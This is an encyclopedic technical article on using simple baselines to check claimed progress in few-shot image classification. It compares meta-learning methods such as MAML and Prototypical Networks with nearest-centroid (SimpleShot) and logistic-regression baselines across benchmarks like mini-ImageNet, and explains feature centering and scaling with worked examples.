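# Simple baselines as a check on claimed progress in machine learning: the evidence from few-shot learning

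## Few-shot classification, meta-learning and the purpose of a simple baseline

In machine learning, a simple baseline is a standard method that takes little compute and lacks the component that researchers credit for a new method's success. Researchers usually justify a new method by its higher score on a benchmark, a public set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring. But the score reflects the whole system, and a new method often includes several changes, such as a new training procedure, a larger network and more careful tuning. Running a simple baseline on the same benchmark shows whether the new component was necessary for the score.

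The best-documented use of simple baselines to check claimed progress comes from few-shot image classification, in which a model learns to recognise new classes of image from a handful of labelled examples of each. The leading methods of 2016 to 2019 relied on meta-learning, or training a model across many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. From 2019, several groups reported that far simpler classifiers matched or beat many of these methods, and researchers have disputed ever since how widely that result holds.

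### The task

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave few-shot classification the form that most later work has kept. In an N-way K-shot task, a classifier receives K labelled examples of each of N classes absent from its earlier training, and must assign unlabelled examples to those classes. Each such test problem is called an episode. The labelled examples are its support set, and the examples to classify are its query set.

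A 5-way 1-shot episode might use the classes electric guitar, school bus, lion, vase and ant. The support set holds five labelled photographs, one per class. The query set might hold 15 more of each class, 75 in all, and the classifier has to assign each of them one of the five labels. Chance accuracy is 1/N, here 20%, or 15 of the 75. Accuracy on a single episode is noisy because it depends a good deal on which photograph of each class was labelled. Papers therefore report an average over many episodes, often 600, each with freshly drawn classes and images.

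Five photographs are too few to train a neural network, so few-shot classification assumes a much larger supply of labelled images from other classes, called the base classes. The classes in the test episodes are called the novel classes. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018) states that base and novel data must share neither classes nor images, whereas the support and query sets of one episode share classes but not images. Most benchmarks also reserve validation classes for choosing settings such as the length of training.

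This set-up leaves open how to train on the base classes. In whole-classification training, the ordinary method, researchers train one network to recognise all the base classes at once, then discard its final layer. The remaining layers form a backbone, which turns an image into a feature vector (a list of numbers). The alternative is episodic training, a form of meta-learning in which each training step imitates a test episode, with its own support and query sets drawn from the base classes. Much of the argument over simple baselines is about whether episodic training is any better than whole-classification training.

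"Few-shot" has since gained a second meaning, which is now more familiar. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used it for placing worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text given to a language model, without changing the model's weights. They noted that in both uses a model learns from a broad range of tasks and then adapts quickly to a new one. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, treat few-shot prompting as a special case of few-shot learning, but warn that "learning" can mislead, because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do. In few-shot classification, the term still means learning new classes from labelled examples. Several few-shot image classifiers also leave the network's weights unchanged, so fixed weights do not distinguish the two uses.

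### Three meta-learning methods

Matching Networks, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, classifies a query by comparing it with every support image. A neural network turns the images into feature vectors, and a softmax converts the cosine similarities between the query x and the support images xᵢ into positive weights a(x, xᵢ) that sum to one. The prediction is the weighted sum of the support labels, Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ)yᵢ. For each training step, Vinyals and colleagues drew a few classes at random, drew a support set and a batch of further images from them, and adjusted the network to raise the probability of the batch's correct labels given the support set. They followed the principle that "test and train conditions must match". A network that will be tested on five classes with one example of each should be trained on tasks of that kind, rather than on separating dozens of familiar classes with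 hundreds of examples each. They also proposed full context embeddings, an extension in which an image's feature vector depends on the rest of the support set.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, compared the query with one point per class instead. That point, the prototype cₖ, is the average of the feature vectors of class k's support images. With g(x) for the feature vector of a query x, the probability of class k is

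p(k | x) = exp(−‖g(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖g(x) − cⱼ‖²).

In each training episode, the method computes the prototypes from the support set, then changes the network's weights to lower the average negative log-probability of the correct class over the queries. For 5-way 1-shot tests, Snell and colleagues trained on 30-way episodes, and they conjectured that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions. They hoped to learn a feature space suited to a very simple classification rule, because they thought a more complex classifier would overfit with so little data. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes the method as nearest-centroid classification in a meta-learned space, which suggests an obvious baseline that keeps the centroid rule but learns the space by whole-classification training.

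MAML, introduced by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, searches for initial network weights θ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent on a new support set produce a good classifier. The inner step adapts the weights to task i using its support examples: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the error on the task and α is a step size. The outer step measures the error of the adapted weights on fresh examples from the same task and moves the *initial* weights to reduce it: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′). Ordinary pre-training also supplies weights for fine-tuning (further training on a new task), but it does not aim for weights that adapt well to a few examples. Finn and colleagues showed the difference on sine waves of varying height and phase. Pre-training on all the waves together gave the network contradictory answers for the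 same input, and it could not then fit a new wave from a handful of points. The network trained with MAML could, even when all the points lay in one half of the range. Whether quick adaptation also explains MAML's accuracy on images became a separate question.

### The benchmarks

Early work used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Vinyals and colleagues already reached 98.1% on its 5-way 1-shot task in 2016, which left little room for later methods to differ. They also built mini-ImageNet from the large photograph collection ImageNet: 100 classes with 600 images each, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels so that the whole set fits in a computer's memory. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Ravi and Larochelle (2017), in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, replaced this with a different set of 100 classes, 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20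 for testing, and their version became the standard. A mini-ImageNet score from the 2016 paper is therefore not comparable with later ones. (Finn and colleagues give the new split as 64/12/24, against the 64/16/20 of the other papers.)

Splitting classes at random can put closely related ones in both the training and test sets. In *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) pointed out that "pipe organ" is a training class in mini-ImageNet and "electric guitar" is a test class. Their benchmark, tieredImageNet, groups 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broad categories and keeps each category whole, so all musical instruments are in the same split. Some similarity between training and test classes remains, since hounds and terriers are training categories and working dogs are a test category.

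CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, is the source of a similar pair of benchmarks. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* introduced CIFAR-FS, which splits the classes at random. *TADAM* (2018) introduced FC100, which splits them by superclass, so that people and insects, for example, appear only at test time. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019) reports results on both and treats FC100 as the harder. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so its episodes require fine distinctions between similar classes. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) split CUB into 100 base, 50 validation and 50 novel species. They also tested networks trained on mini-ImageNet on CUB to create a domain shift, a difference in kind between training and test data.

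Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, departed furthest from the original setup. They combined ten existing datasets, including ones of aircraft, textures, fungi, flowers and quick sketches, and used two only for testing: traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO. Each episode draws on a single dataset, but the number of classes (up to 50) and the number of examples per class vary. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) lists MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as test datasets added later.

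| Benchmark | Source of images | Training / validation / test classes | Basis of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | ImageNet | 64 / 16 / 20 | random |
| tieredImageNet | ImageNet | 351 / 97 / 160 | broad categories (20 / 6 / 8) |
| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-100 | 64 / 16 / 20 | random |
| FC100 | CIFAR-100 | 60 / 20 / 20 | superclasses (12 / 4 / 4) |
| CUB | photographs of birds | 100 / 50 / 50 | random |
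| Meta-Dataset | ten datasets at first | roughly 70% / 15% / 15% in eight datasets | two datasets for testing only |

### Four comparisons

A researcher can compare a new method's score with that of a trivial predictor, a simple baseline, an ablated version of the method, or the best published method. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* that researchers should compare a new deep-learning method with the last three. They use the trivial predictor as the zero point of their scale.

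A trivial predictor is a rule that learns nothing about the inputs, such as always giving the most common class. Beating it shows only that a method extracts some information from the images. Any constant answer scores exactly 20% in a balanced 5-way episode but 2% in a 50-way episode of Meta-Dataset, so an accuracy of 30% would be poor in the first case and respectable in the second.

Comparing a new method with a simple baseline shows whether a simpler method can reach the same score without the new component. Few-shot research had such baselines from the start. Vinyals and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, took its features, and gave each query the label of its nearest support image. This scored 36.6% on the 5-way 1-shot task in their version of mini-ImageNet. Comparing raw pixels instead scored 23.0%, and Matching Networks scored between 41.2% and 46.6%, depending on the variant.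 Triantafillou and colleagues later offered a set of baselines "for quantifying the benefit of meta-learning", which trained a classifier on all the training classes at once instead of using episodes.

In an ablation, a researcher removes one component from the new method and measures how much accuracy falls. When Finn and colleagues dropped the second derivatives that MAML's outer step requires, 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet went from 48.70% to 48.07%, a difference well inside the margin of error. An ablation cannot replace a simple baseline, because it keeps the rest of the new method and so cannot show whether a different method would score as well without the component. For example, in results from Ravi and Larochelle that Snell and colleagues reprint, full context embeddings raise the 5-shot accuracy of Matching Networks from 51.09% to 55.31%. By ablation, the component adds about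 four points, but Prototypical Networks score 68.20% without anything like it.

Comparing a new method with the best published one shows whether it sets a record, but it is a weak guide to why the new method scores higher, because successive records often use different networks. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) collected earlier results on 1-shot mini-ImageNet. Methods with four-layer backbones scored between 43.6% and 56.2%, and methods with the deeper ResNet-12 scored between 55.7% and 62.6%. The two ranges barely overlap, so a researcher might have moved a long way up that list by changing only the backbone.

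### The argument from a baseline

What a simple baseline proves depends on four premises.

1. The baseline lacks the component that supposedly produces the new method's accuracy.
2. Both methods had equal networks, data and tuning.
3. The measurement of the difference between them is reliable.
4. The benchmark represents the goal for which researchers want the component.

If the baseline ties with the new method, then given the first three premises, the component is not needed to reach that score on that benchmark. The fourth premise extends that conclusion to the goal behind the benchmark, such as recognising rare species from a few photographs.

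The meaning of a tie depends on how the baseline differs from the method it is compared with. A nearest-centroid classifier on features from whole-classification training uses the same rule as Prototypical Networks, so the comparison isolates how the network learned its features. The same baseline lacks two components of MAML, episodic training and gradient steps on the support set. A tie with MAML would show that the score can be reached without them, but a win for MAML would not show which of the two had helped.

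The premise that early comparisons met least well was that methods were tested on equal terms. Chen and colleagues complained that differences in implementation obscured the real gains, and that researchers could badly underestimate a baseline, for example by training it without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes that add variety to the training images). Papers even labelled the same score differently. Snell and colleagues list a nearest-neighbour baseline at 28.86% on 1-shot mini-ImageNet and their own method, Prototypical Networks, at 49.42%. Finn and colleagues, who took their figures from the same source, give 28.86% as the score of a *fine-tuning* baseline and put nearest neighbour at 41.08%. If Finn and colleagues' labels are correct, the lead of Prototypical Networks over nearest neighbour shrinks from about 21 points to about 8.

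The Omniglot baselines of Ren and colleagues are odder still, because training lowered their accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classification scored 59.6% with features from an untrained network with random weights, and 52.5% after ordinary training on the base classes. Prototypical Networks reached 94.6%. Ren and colleagues had set aside most of the images as unlabelled, which left two labelled drawings per character. Ordinary training may be unsuited to so little data, or the baseline may have needed better tuning, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which. The same kind of baseline had reached 80.0% in the comparison by Vinyals and colleagues, which used more labelled drawings per character.

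The headline scores on 1-shot mini-ImageNet are 48.70% ± 1.84 for MAML and 49.42% ± 0.78 for Prototypical Networks, with 95% confidence intervals. The second interval lies within the first, so the scores are not a reliable basis for ranking one method above the other. The comparison is also unequal, since the MAML network had 32 filters per layer and the Prototypical one had 64.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. Vinyals and colleagues compared Matching Networks with features from Inception, a strong image classifier of the time, on full-size ImageNet. Matching Networks won by 93.2% to 87.6% with 118 randomly chosen classes held out for testing, but lost by 58.8% to 59.8% with the 118 breeds of dog held out instead. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that training on random mixtures of classes had prepared the network badly for telling similar classes apart. The two benchmarks,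 each used alone, would have led to opposite conclusions about whether episodic training helps.

If a baseline and the method it is compared with differ in more than the component being tested, the effect on the conclusion depends on which had the advantage and on the result. If the baseline ties despite a weaker network or less tuning, the tie is stronger evidence that the component is unnecessary than a tie on equal terms would be. If the baseline had the larger network, a tie may show only that a larger network can make up for the missing component. If a poorly trained baseline loses, the loss is hardly evidence that the component helps.

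Even a clean tie does not show that the component is useless everywhere. It might matter with more examples per class, with novel classes less like the base classes, or on problems to which the baseline does not apply. MAML works for regression and for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), where there may be no classes with examples to average. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* notes that Prototypical Networks do not readily extend beyond supervised learning, and a nearest-centroid baseline has the same limit.

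## Building a nearest-centroid baseline

*SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) combined the nearest-centroid rule of Prototypical Networks with whole-classification training and tested this baseline with six backbones. Subtracting a mean from the feature vectors and rescaling them to a fixed length raised its 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet by 6 to 17 points with no further training. With the smallest backbone, the baseline looked competitive only after these two operations.

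### The procedure

SimpleShot has a training stage (steps 1 to 3), which runs once, and a classification stage (steps 4 to 6), which runs in every episode.

1. Train a backbone f on all the base classes at once. A final linear layer with weights W turns the feature vector f(I) of an image I into one score per base class, Wᵀf(I). Training adjusts f and W together to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct class.
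2. Discard the linear layer and freeze the backbone. Each image now has a fixed feature vector.
3. Compute the mean feature vector x̄ of all the base-class images and store it.
4. Pass the episode's support and query images through the backbone. Subtract x̄ from each feature vector and scale the result to length one.
5. Average the support vectors of each class k to get its centroid cₖ. In a 1-shot episode the centroid is simply the one support vector.
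6. Give each query x the label of the nearest centroid, the class k with the smallest distance ‖x − cₖ‖.

On mini-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained each network from random weights for 90 passes through the base images, in batches of 256 and with ordinary data augmentation. They cut the learning rate tenfold after passes 45 and 66. They kept the version of the network with the best 1-shot accuracy on the validation classes, which they could measure after each pass. They therefore used episodes to help choose when to stop training, but not to adjust the weights.

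The rule in step 6 is simpler than it looks. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − cₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2cₖ·x + ‖cₖ‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of 2cₖ·x − ‖cₖ‖². This makes the method a linear classifier, as Snell and colleagues pointed out for Prototypical Networks. Its weights come directly from the class averages, whereas logistic regression on the same features would fit them by optimisation.

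When a class has several examples, averaging them also works better than comparing the query with each one separately. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, tried three rules on the same features, taken from a network trained with a distance-based loss. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, the nearest centroid scored 78.3%. The softmax-weighted vote of Matching Networks, with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, scored 77.2%, and a majority vote among the nearest support images scored 73.5%. With one example per class, the three rules give identical answers.

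### Centering and scaling

Centering replaces each feature vector x with x − x̄, where x̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ is the mean feature vector of the n base-class images. Scaling replaces x with x/‖x‖, which keeps its direction and sets its length to one.

Centering alone cannot change a prediction, because it shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the difference between a query and a centroid unchanged: (x − x̄) − (c − x̄) = x − c. It matters only if scaling follows. Scaling keeps only each point's direction from the origin, and centering changes those directions by moving the origin to the mean of the base-class features. If scaling came first, centering would again leave every distance unchanged.

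Scaling vectors to length one turns the comparison of distances into a comparison of angles. For two such vectors u and v at an angle θ, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so the closest vector is the one at the smallest angle. Whole-classification training gives a reason to prefer angles. Doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every base-class score in Wᵀx, which changes the confidence of the prediction but not the predicted class. Raw Euclidean distance, however, counts a difference in length as a difference between images.

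Prototypical Networks do not have this mismatch, because their training loss already uses Euclidean distance. When Wang and colleagues applied both operations to a trained four-layer Prototypical Network, its 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet rose only from 49.56% to 50.12%.

Implementations can differ slightly when there are several examples per class. SimpleShot scales the support vectors before averaging them, which makes the centroid of a scattered class shorter than that of a compact one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) built nearly the same baseline at about the same time in *Meta-Baseline*. They did no centering, averaged the raw vectors, and compared the query with the average by cosine similarity, so the centroid's length has no effect.

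### A worked example

Suppose feature vectors have two numbers and the base-class mean is (3, 3). A 2-way 1-shot episode has support vectors A = (4, 3) and B = (7, 8). The query (9, 4) belongs to class A.

| Operation | A | B | Query | Distance to A | Distance to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 3) | (7, 8) | (9, 4) | 5.10 | 4.47 | B (wrong) |
| centering only | (1, 0) | (4, 5) | (6, 1) | 5.10 | 4.47 | B (wrong) |
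| scaling only | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.66, 0.75) | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.22 | 0.43 | A |
| centering, then scaling | (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.99, 0.16) | 0.16 | 0.71 | A |

On raw features, the query goes to B largely because both vectors are long, with lengths of 9.8 and 10.6, against 5 for A. Scaling removes the effect of length, and the query correctly goes to A. With centering before scaling, B is more than four times as far from the query as A is, compared with about twice as far with scaling alone. Centering helps because A and B both contain a large component that they share with the base-class mean, and removing it increases the angle between them from 12 degrees to 51.

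The method works well on these numbers, but if classes differed mainly in the length of their feature vectors, scaling the vectors to equal length would discard the information that separates them.

### Results on mini-ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested each version on 10,000 five-way episodes with 15 queries per class. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.2 points.

| Backbone | 1-shot: raw | 1-shot: scaled | 1-shot: centered and scaled | 5-shot: raw | 5-shot: scaled | 5-shot: centered and scaled |
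|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-layer network | 33.17 | 48.08 | 49.69 | 63.25 | 66.49 | 66.92 |
| ResNet-10 | 54.45 | 57.85 | 60.85 | 76.98 | 78.73 | 78.40 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.06 | 60.16 | 62.85 | 78.63 | 79.94 | 80.02 |
| wide ResNet | 57.26 | 61.22 | 63.50 | 78.99 | 81.00 | 80.33 |
| MobileNet | 55.70 | 59.43 | 61.30 | 77.46 | 78.00 | 78.37 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.81 | 61.49 | 64.29 | 80.43 | 81.48 | 81.50 |

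The four-layer network shows how badly a careless baseline can mislead. On raw features, its 1-shot accuracy is 33.17%, where guessing gives 20%. The weakest of the fourteen published four-layer methods that Wang and colleagues listed scored 43.44%. A researcher who tested only raw features would have reported that meta-learning beats ordinary training by at least ten points. Centering and scaling the features raises accuracy to 49.69% with the same weights, slightly above the published scores of MAML and Prototypical Networks.

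Both operations help far more with one example per class than with five. In the 5-shot columns, centering adds less than half a point at best, and it slightly lowers accuracy with ResNet-10 and the wide ResNet. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a ResNet-12. On identical features, switching from squared Euclidean distance to cosine similarity raised their 1-shot accuracy from 56.29% to 60.58%, but their 5-shot accuracy only from 78.93% to 79.24%.

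*Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty et al., 2023) describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In spaces with many dimensions, some points are hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of many other points. Points close to the mean of the data are especially likely to be hubs. If the only support image of a class is a hub, it attracts queries from every class. More labelled examples weaken the effect, but a 1-shot classifier has only one per class. Features that lie on a sphere and average to zero produce fewer hubs, and centering followed by scaling is an attempt to approximate this arrangement.

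Centering does not always help. Trosten and colleagues averaged 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet over six classifiers, most of them transductive (they use all the unlabelled queries of an episode together). Adding centering to scaling raised the average from 68.2% to 69.6% with a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 74.3% to 71.3% with a wide ResNet. Centering also lowered both of their measures of hubs in the ResNet-18 features, but in the wide-ResNet features it raised one and slightly lowered the other. The type of network alone does not determine whether centering helps, since in SimpleShot's own results centering raised a wide ResNet's 1-shot accuracy by more than two points.

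One possible cause is that the mean of the base classes is a poor estimate of the mean of the novel classes. *Alleviating the Sample Selection Bias in Few-shot Learning* (2022) reports that the novel classes in an episode tend to share a direction, which makes them harder to tell apart. Its method removes that direction instead of subtracting the base-class mean. The best estimate of the direction uses the queries, which an ordinary few-shot classifier is not allowed to pool. For a plain baseline, a practical approach is to use the validation classes to compare scaling with and without centering for each backbone, and to fix the choice before testing.

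### Comparison with published methods

Wang and colleagues wrote that their baseline, SimpleShot, had the highest accuracy for three of five types of network. Their table lists no other method for two of the three, MobileNet and DenseNet, so only the third win, among the ResNets, was over other methods. With ResNet-18, SimpleShot reached 62.85% at 1-shot, compared with 59.23% for the best rival in the table. At 5-shot, even the raw features of ResNet-18 reached 78.63%, compared with 76.70% for the best rival.

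With the four-layer network, SimpleShot ranked in the middle of the methods compared. Nine of the fourteen rivals had higher 1-shot scores, several by less than a percentage point. It also lost to Prototypical Networks on tieredImageNet with this backbone, by 51.02% to 53.31% at 1-shot and 68.98% to 72.69% at 5-shot. On the superclass split of CIFAR-100, it tied with the meta-learning method TADAM at 1-shot and lost at 5-shot, by 53.63% to 56.10%.

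The strongest rival was FEAT, from *Few-Shot Learning via Embedding Adaptation with Set-to-Set Functions* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2018). It beat SimpleShot on 1-shot mini-ImageNet by 55.15% to 49.69% with the four-layer network, and by 65.10% to 63.50% with the wide ResNet. Ye and colleagues reasoned that the features that separate cats from dogs may be useless for separating cats from tigers, so FEAT adjusts the class centroids to each episode. It passes them through a Transformer, a network that updates each member of a set using the others, and then compares the queries with the adjusted centroids.

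FEAT uses both whole-classification and episodic training, so its lead is not clear evidence that episodic training is better. Ye and colleagues first trained the backbone to classify all the base classes, as in SimpleShot, and then trained the whole system on episodes. They also pre-trained Prototypical Networks this way, and these reached 52.61% with the four-layer network. So about half of FEAT's lead over SimpleShot can be obtained without the Transformer. The Transformer made a larger difference with a ResNet-12 in a revised version of their paper, where FEAT reached 66.78% and the pre-trained Prototypical Networks reached 62.39%.

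### Scores copied from other papers

Wang and colleagues ran their own baseline but took most of the rival scores from earlier papers. They acknowledged that those papers used different networks and tried to limit the effect by grouping similar ones. The papers also differed in how they trained the networks, which this grouping does not control for.

In their table, Prototypical Networks with ResNet-18 score 54.16%, which is 8.7 points below SimpleShot. That figure is copied from the 2019 study *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*. With the wide ResNet, the score is 62.60%, copied from Ye and colleagues, and the gap is only 0.9 points. The larger backbone is unlikely to explain the narrower gap, since the same change raised SimpleShot's accuracy by less than a point. A likelier explanation is that Ye and colleagues pre-trained the methods they compared with their own. Matching Networks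 even moved ahead of SimpleShot in the wide-ResNet group, with 64.03%.

Laenen and Bertinetto later trained both SimpleShot and Prototypical Networks with a ResNet-12, and applied centering and scaling to both. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet, SimpleShot scored 62.16% and Prototypical Networks scored 61.32% after they tuned the composition of the training episodes. On tieredImageNet, Prototypical Networks scored 66.89% and SimpleShot 66.67%. SimpleShot's large lead in 2019 had come mostly from differences in training, but it still reached about the same accuracy without episodic training.

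The baseline scored lower in the 2019 paper's one nearly equal comparison. Wang and colleagues trained their own four-layer Prototypical Network and applied the same centering and scaling to it. It scored 50.12% at 1-shot and 68.51% at 5-shot, against 49.69% and 66.92% for SimpleShot. They later added the network's settings and trained weights to their public code so that others could repeat the test.

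### Later use

All these accuracies are now dated because they come from small networks trained only on the base classes of one benchmark, but the recipe has lasted better. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) still center and scale the fixed features of large pre-trained models. They subtract the mean feature of the support images, so they don't need the data used to train the backbone. In their tests, more elaborate methods given the same features did not materially improve on a simple classifier.

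Researchers also use SimpleShot to evaluate backbones. Because the classifier has nothing to train, a difference in its accuracy between two backbones reflects their features, not classifier tuning. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) uses it this way, with 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class. *Nanopath* (2026), a benchmark for models of microscope images of tissue, includes it as one of several fixed tests, with 16 labelled images per class. The backbone processes each image only once, so the benchmark can repeat the classification with 1,000 different draws of the support set using little extra computation.

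## Building a logistic-regression baseline

Tian and colleagues built their 2020 baseline around logistic regression, which fits its weights to the support examples instead of averaging the examples. With a ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet, the baseline roughly matched MetaOptNet, the leading meta-learning method in their comparison. It clearly outperformed MetaOptNet only after they retrained the backbone by self-distillation, which also helps meta-learning methods.

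### The procedure

1. Merge the training tasks. Pool the classes of all the small training tasks into one dataset with one label per class. On mini-ImageNet this gives a single 64-way problem with 38,400 images.
2. Train a backbone on that problem, discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. In each episode, pass the support images through the backbone and scale each feature vector to length one.
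4. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the scaled support features and their labels.
5. Scale the query features in the same way and give each query the most probable class.

Steps 1 and 2 are whole-classification training under another name, so the main difference from SimpleShot is step 4. For an N-way episode, let xᵢ be the scaled feature vector of support image i and yᵢ its class. Logistic regression has a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ for each class k, and it gives the probability of class k as

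p(k | x) = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Fitting it means finding the weights and offsets that minimise

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖².

The first sum is the cross-entropy on the support set, which is small when every labelled image gets a high probability for its own class. The second is the regularisation term, a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is usually the sum of the squared weights. *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (2020) instead uses the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so selects a subset of the features.

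Regularisation matters because the classifier has far more weights than training examples. ResNet-12 produces 640 features, so a 5-way classifier has 3,205 parameters to fit, from only five images at 1-shot. Five 640-dimensional vectors are almost always linearly independent, so some set of weights fits any labelling of them perfectly. Doubling those weights makes the classifier more confident and lowers the cross-entropy further. Without a penalty, the objective therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow until the optimiser stops. With λ above zero, the penalty eventually outweighs the reduction in cross-entropy, so there is a single best set of weights.

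Keeping the backbone frozen saves a lot of time. Tian and colleagues also believed it was more accurate, because an earlier baseline that fine-tuned a wide ResNet on the support images had scored 57.73% at 1-shot, while theirs scored 61.1% with the same architecture. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning works better when the backbone has its own, much lower learning rate. With that change, fine-tuning scored 63.33% at 1-shot and 80.84% at 5-shot on mini-ImageNet, compared with 62.55% and 80.01% for logistic regression on the same network. But fine-tuning took minutes to hours per task, while logistic regression usually took less than a second.

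### The ablation

Tian and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, except that logistic regression replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier. The scores are for 5-way tasks on mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12.

| Version | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour, raw features | 56.29 | 69.96 |
| logistic regression, raw features | 58.74 | 78.31 |
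| with unit-length features | 61.56 | 79.27 |
| with augmented support images | 62.02 | 79.64 |
| with self-distillation | 64.82 | 82.14 |

The largest gain, 8.35 points at 5-shot, comes from replacing nearest neighbour with logistic regression. It is a poor measure of the benefit of fitting weights, because the nearest-neighbour classifier gives a query the label of the single closest support image and ignores the other images of that class. Wang and colleagues also describe SimpleShot as nearest-neighbour classification, but with several examples per class they compare the query with class centroids instead of individual images.

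A later rerun suggests that averaging the support images is enough to produce the whole gain. In *LibFewShot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained the same baseline and compared logistic regression with a classifier they call 1-NN. On raw features at 1-shot, logistic regression scored 58.69% and 1-NN scored 56.74%, both within half a point of the original figures. At 5-shot, logistic regression scored 77.72% and 1-NN scored 78.27%, about eight points above the original nearest-neighbour score. Their description of Prototypical Networks implies that 1-NN compares the query with class averages, which would explain the higher score.

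Scaling the features to unit length adds 2.8 points at 1-shot and about one point at 5-shot. The 1-shot gain ranges from 1.9 points on tieredImageNet to 4.3 on CIFAR-FS. Tian and colleagues also augmented the support set by turning each image into five randomly altered copies before fitting the classifier. This added less than half a point on mini-ImageNet and slightly lowered the 1-shot score on FC100, so a plain baseline can leave it out.

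### Why the classifiers agree at one shot

After scaling, Tian and colleagues found that logistic regression and nearest neighbour performed about equally well at 1-shot, but that logistic regression was well ahead at 5-shot. The fitted weights show why. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

wₖ = (1/2λ) Σᵢ (tᵢₖ − pᵢₖ) xᵢ,

where tᵢₖ is 1 if support image i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₖ is the fitted probability that it does. Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the support vectors. Images of class k count positively and all others negatively, and an image counts for more when the classifier is less sure of it.

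At 1-shot, each class has one support image. If all the support vectors have length one and every pair is separated by the same angle, the classes are interchangeable in the fit, so the offsets are equal and wₖ − wⱼ is a positive multiple of xₖ − xⱼ. Logistic regression then assigns the query x to the class with the largest xₖ·x, which for unit vectors is the class of the nearest support image. In real episodes the angles differ somewhat, so logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classification agree on most queries but not all.

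Raw features break this symmetry because the support vectors differ in length. Logistic regression can easily fit a long vector with confidence, so the vector's coefficient tᵢₖ − pᵢₖ is small, which partly offsets its length. Nearest neighbour has no such correction, which may be why it trails logistic regression by 2.5 points on raw features. Tian and colleagues also attributed the gap to feature scale.

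With five images per class, nearest neighbour still relies on one image for each decision, while logistic regression and the nearest-centroid classifier use all 25. How far those two differ depends partly on λ. Under a very strong penalty, all the fitted probabilities stay close to 1/N, and the weights become

wₖ ≈ (K/2λ)(cₖ − c̄),

where K is the number of images per class, cₖ is the centroid of class k and c̄ is the average of the centroids. Subtracting c̄ from every class does not change which class scores highest, so the weights do the same work as the centroids, although the offsets can differ.

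With a weak penalty, logistic regression can classify images differently from the nearest-centroid rule. Suppose class A's support images have feature vectors (1, 4) and (1, −2), and class B's have (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). The first number separates the classes perfectly and the second is mostly noise. The centroids are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the nearest-centroid rule gets two of the four support images wrong. For example, (1, −2) is 3 units from A's centroid but only 2.24 from B's. Lightly regularised logistic regression puts almost all its weight on the first number and gets all four right.

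With 640 features and 25 images, however, some features will by chance appear to separate the classes, and fitted weights may rely on them. Dvornik, Schmid and Mairal (2019), in *Diversity with Cooperation*, tested a related kind of fitting, in which each class's centroid was a weighted sum of all the support images, with weights learned by gradient descent. At 5-shot on mini-ImageNet, the learned version scored 77.01% and the plain average 77.28%, with confidence intervals of about half a percentage point.

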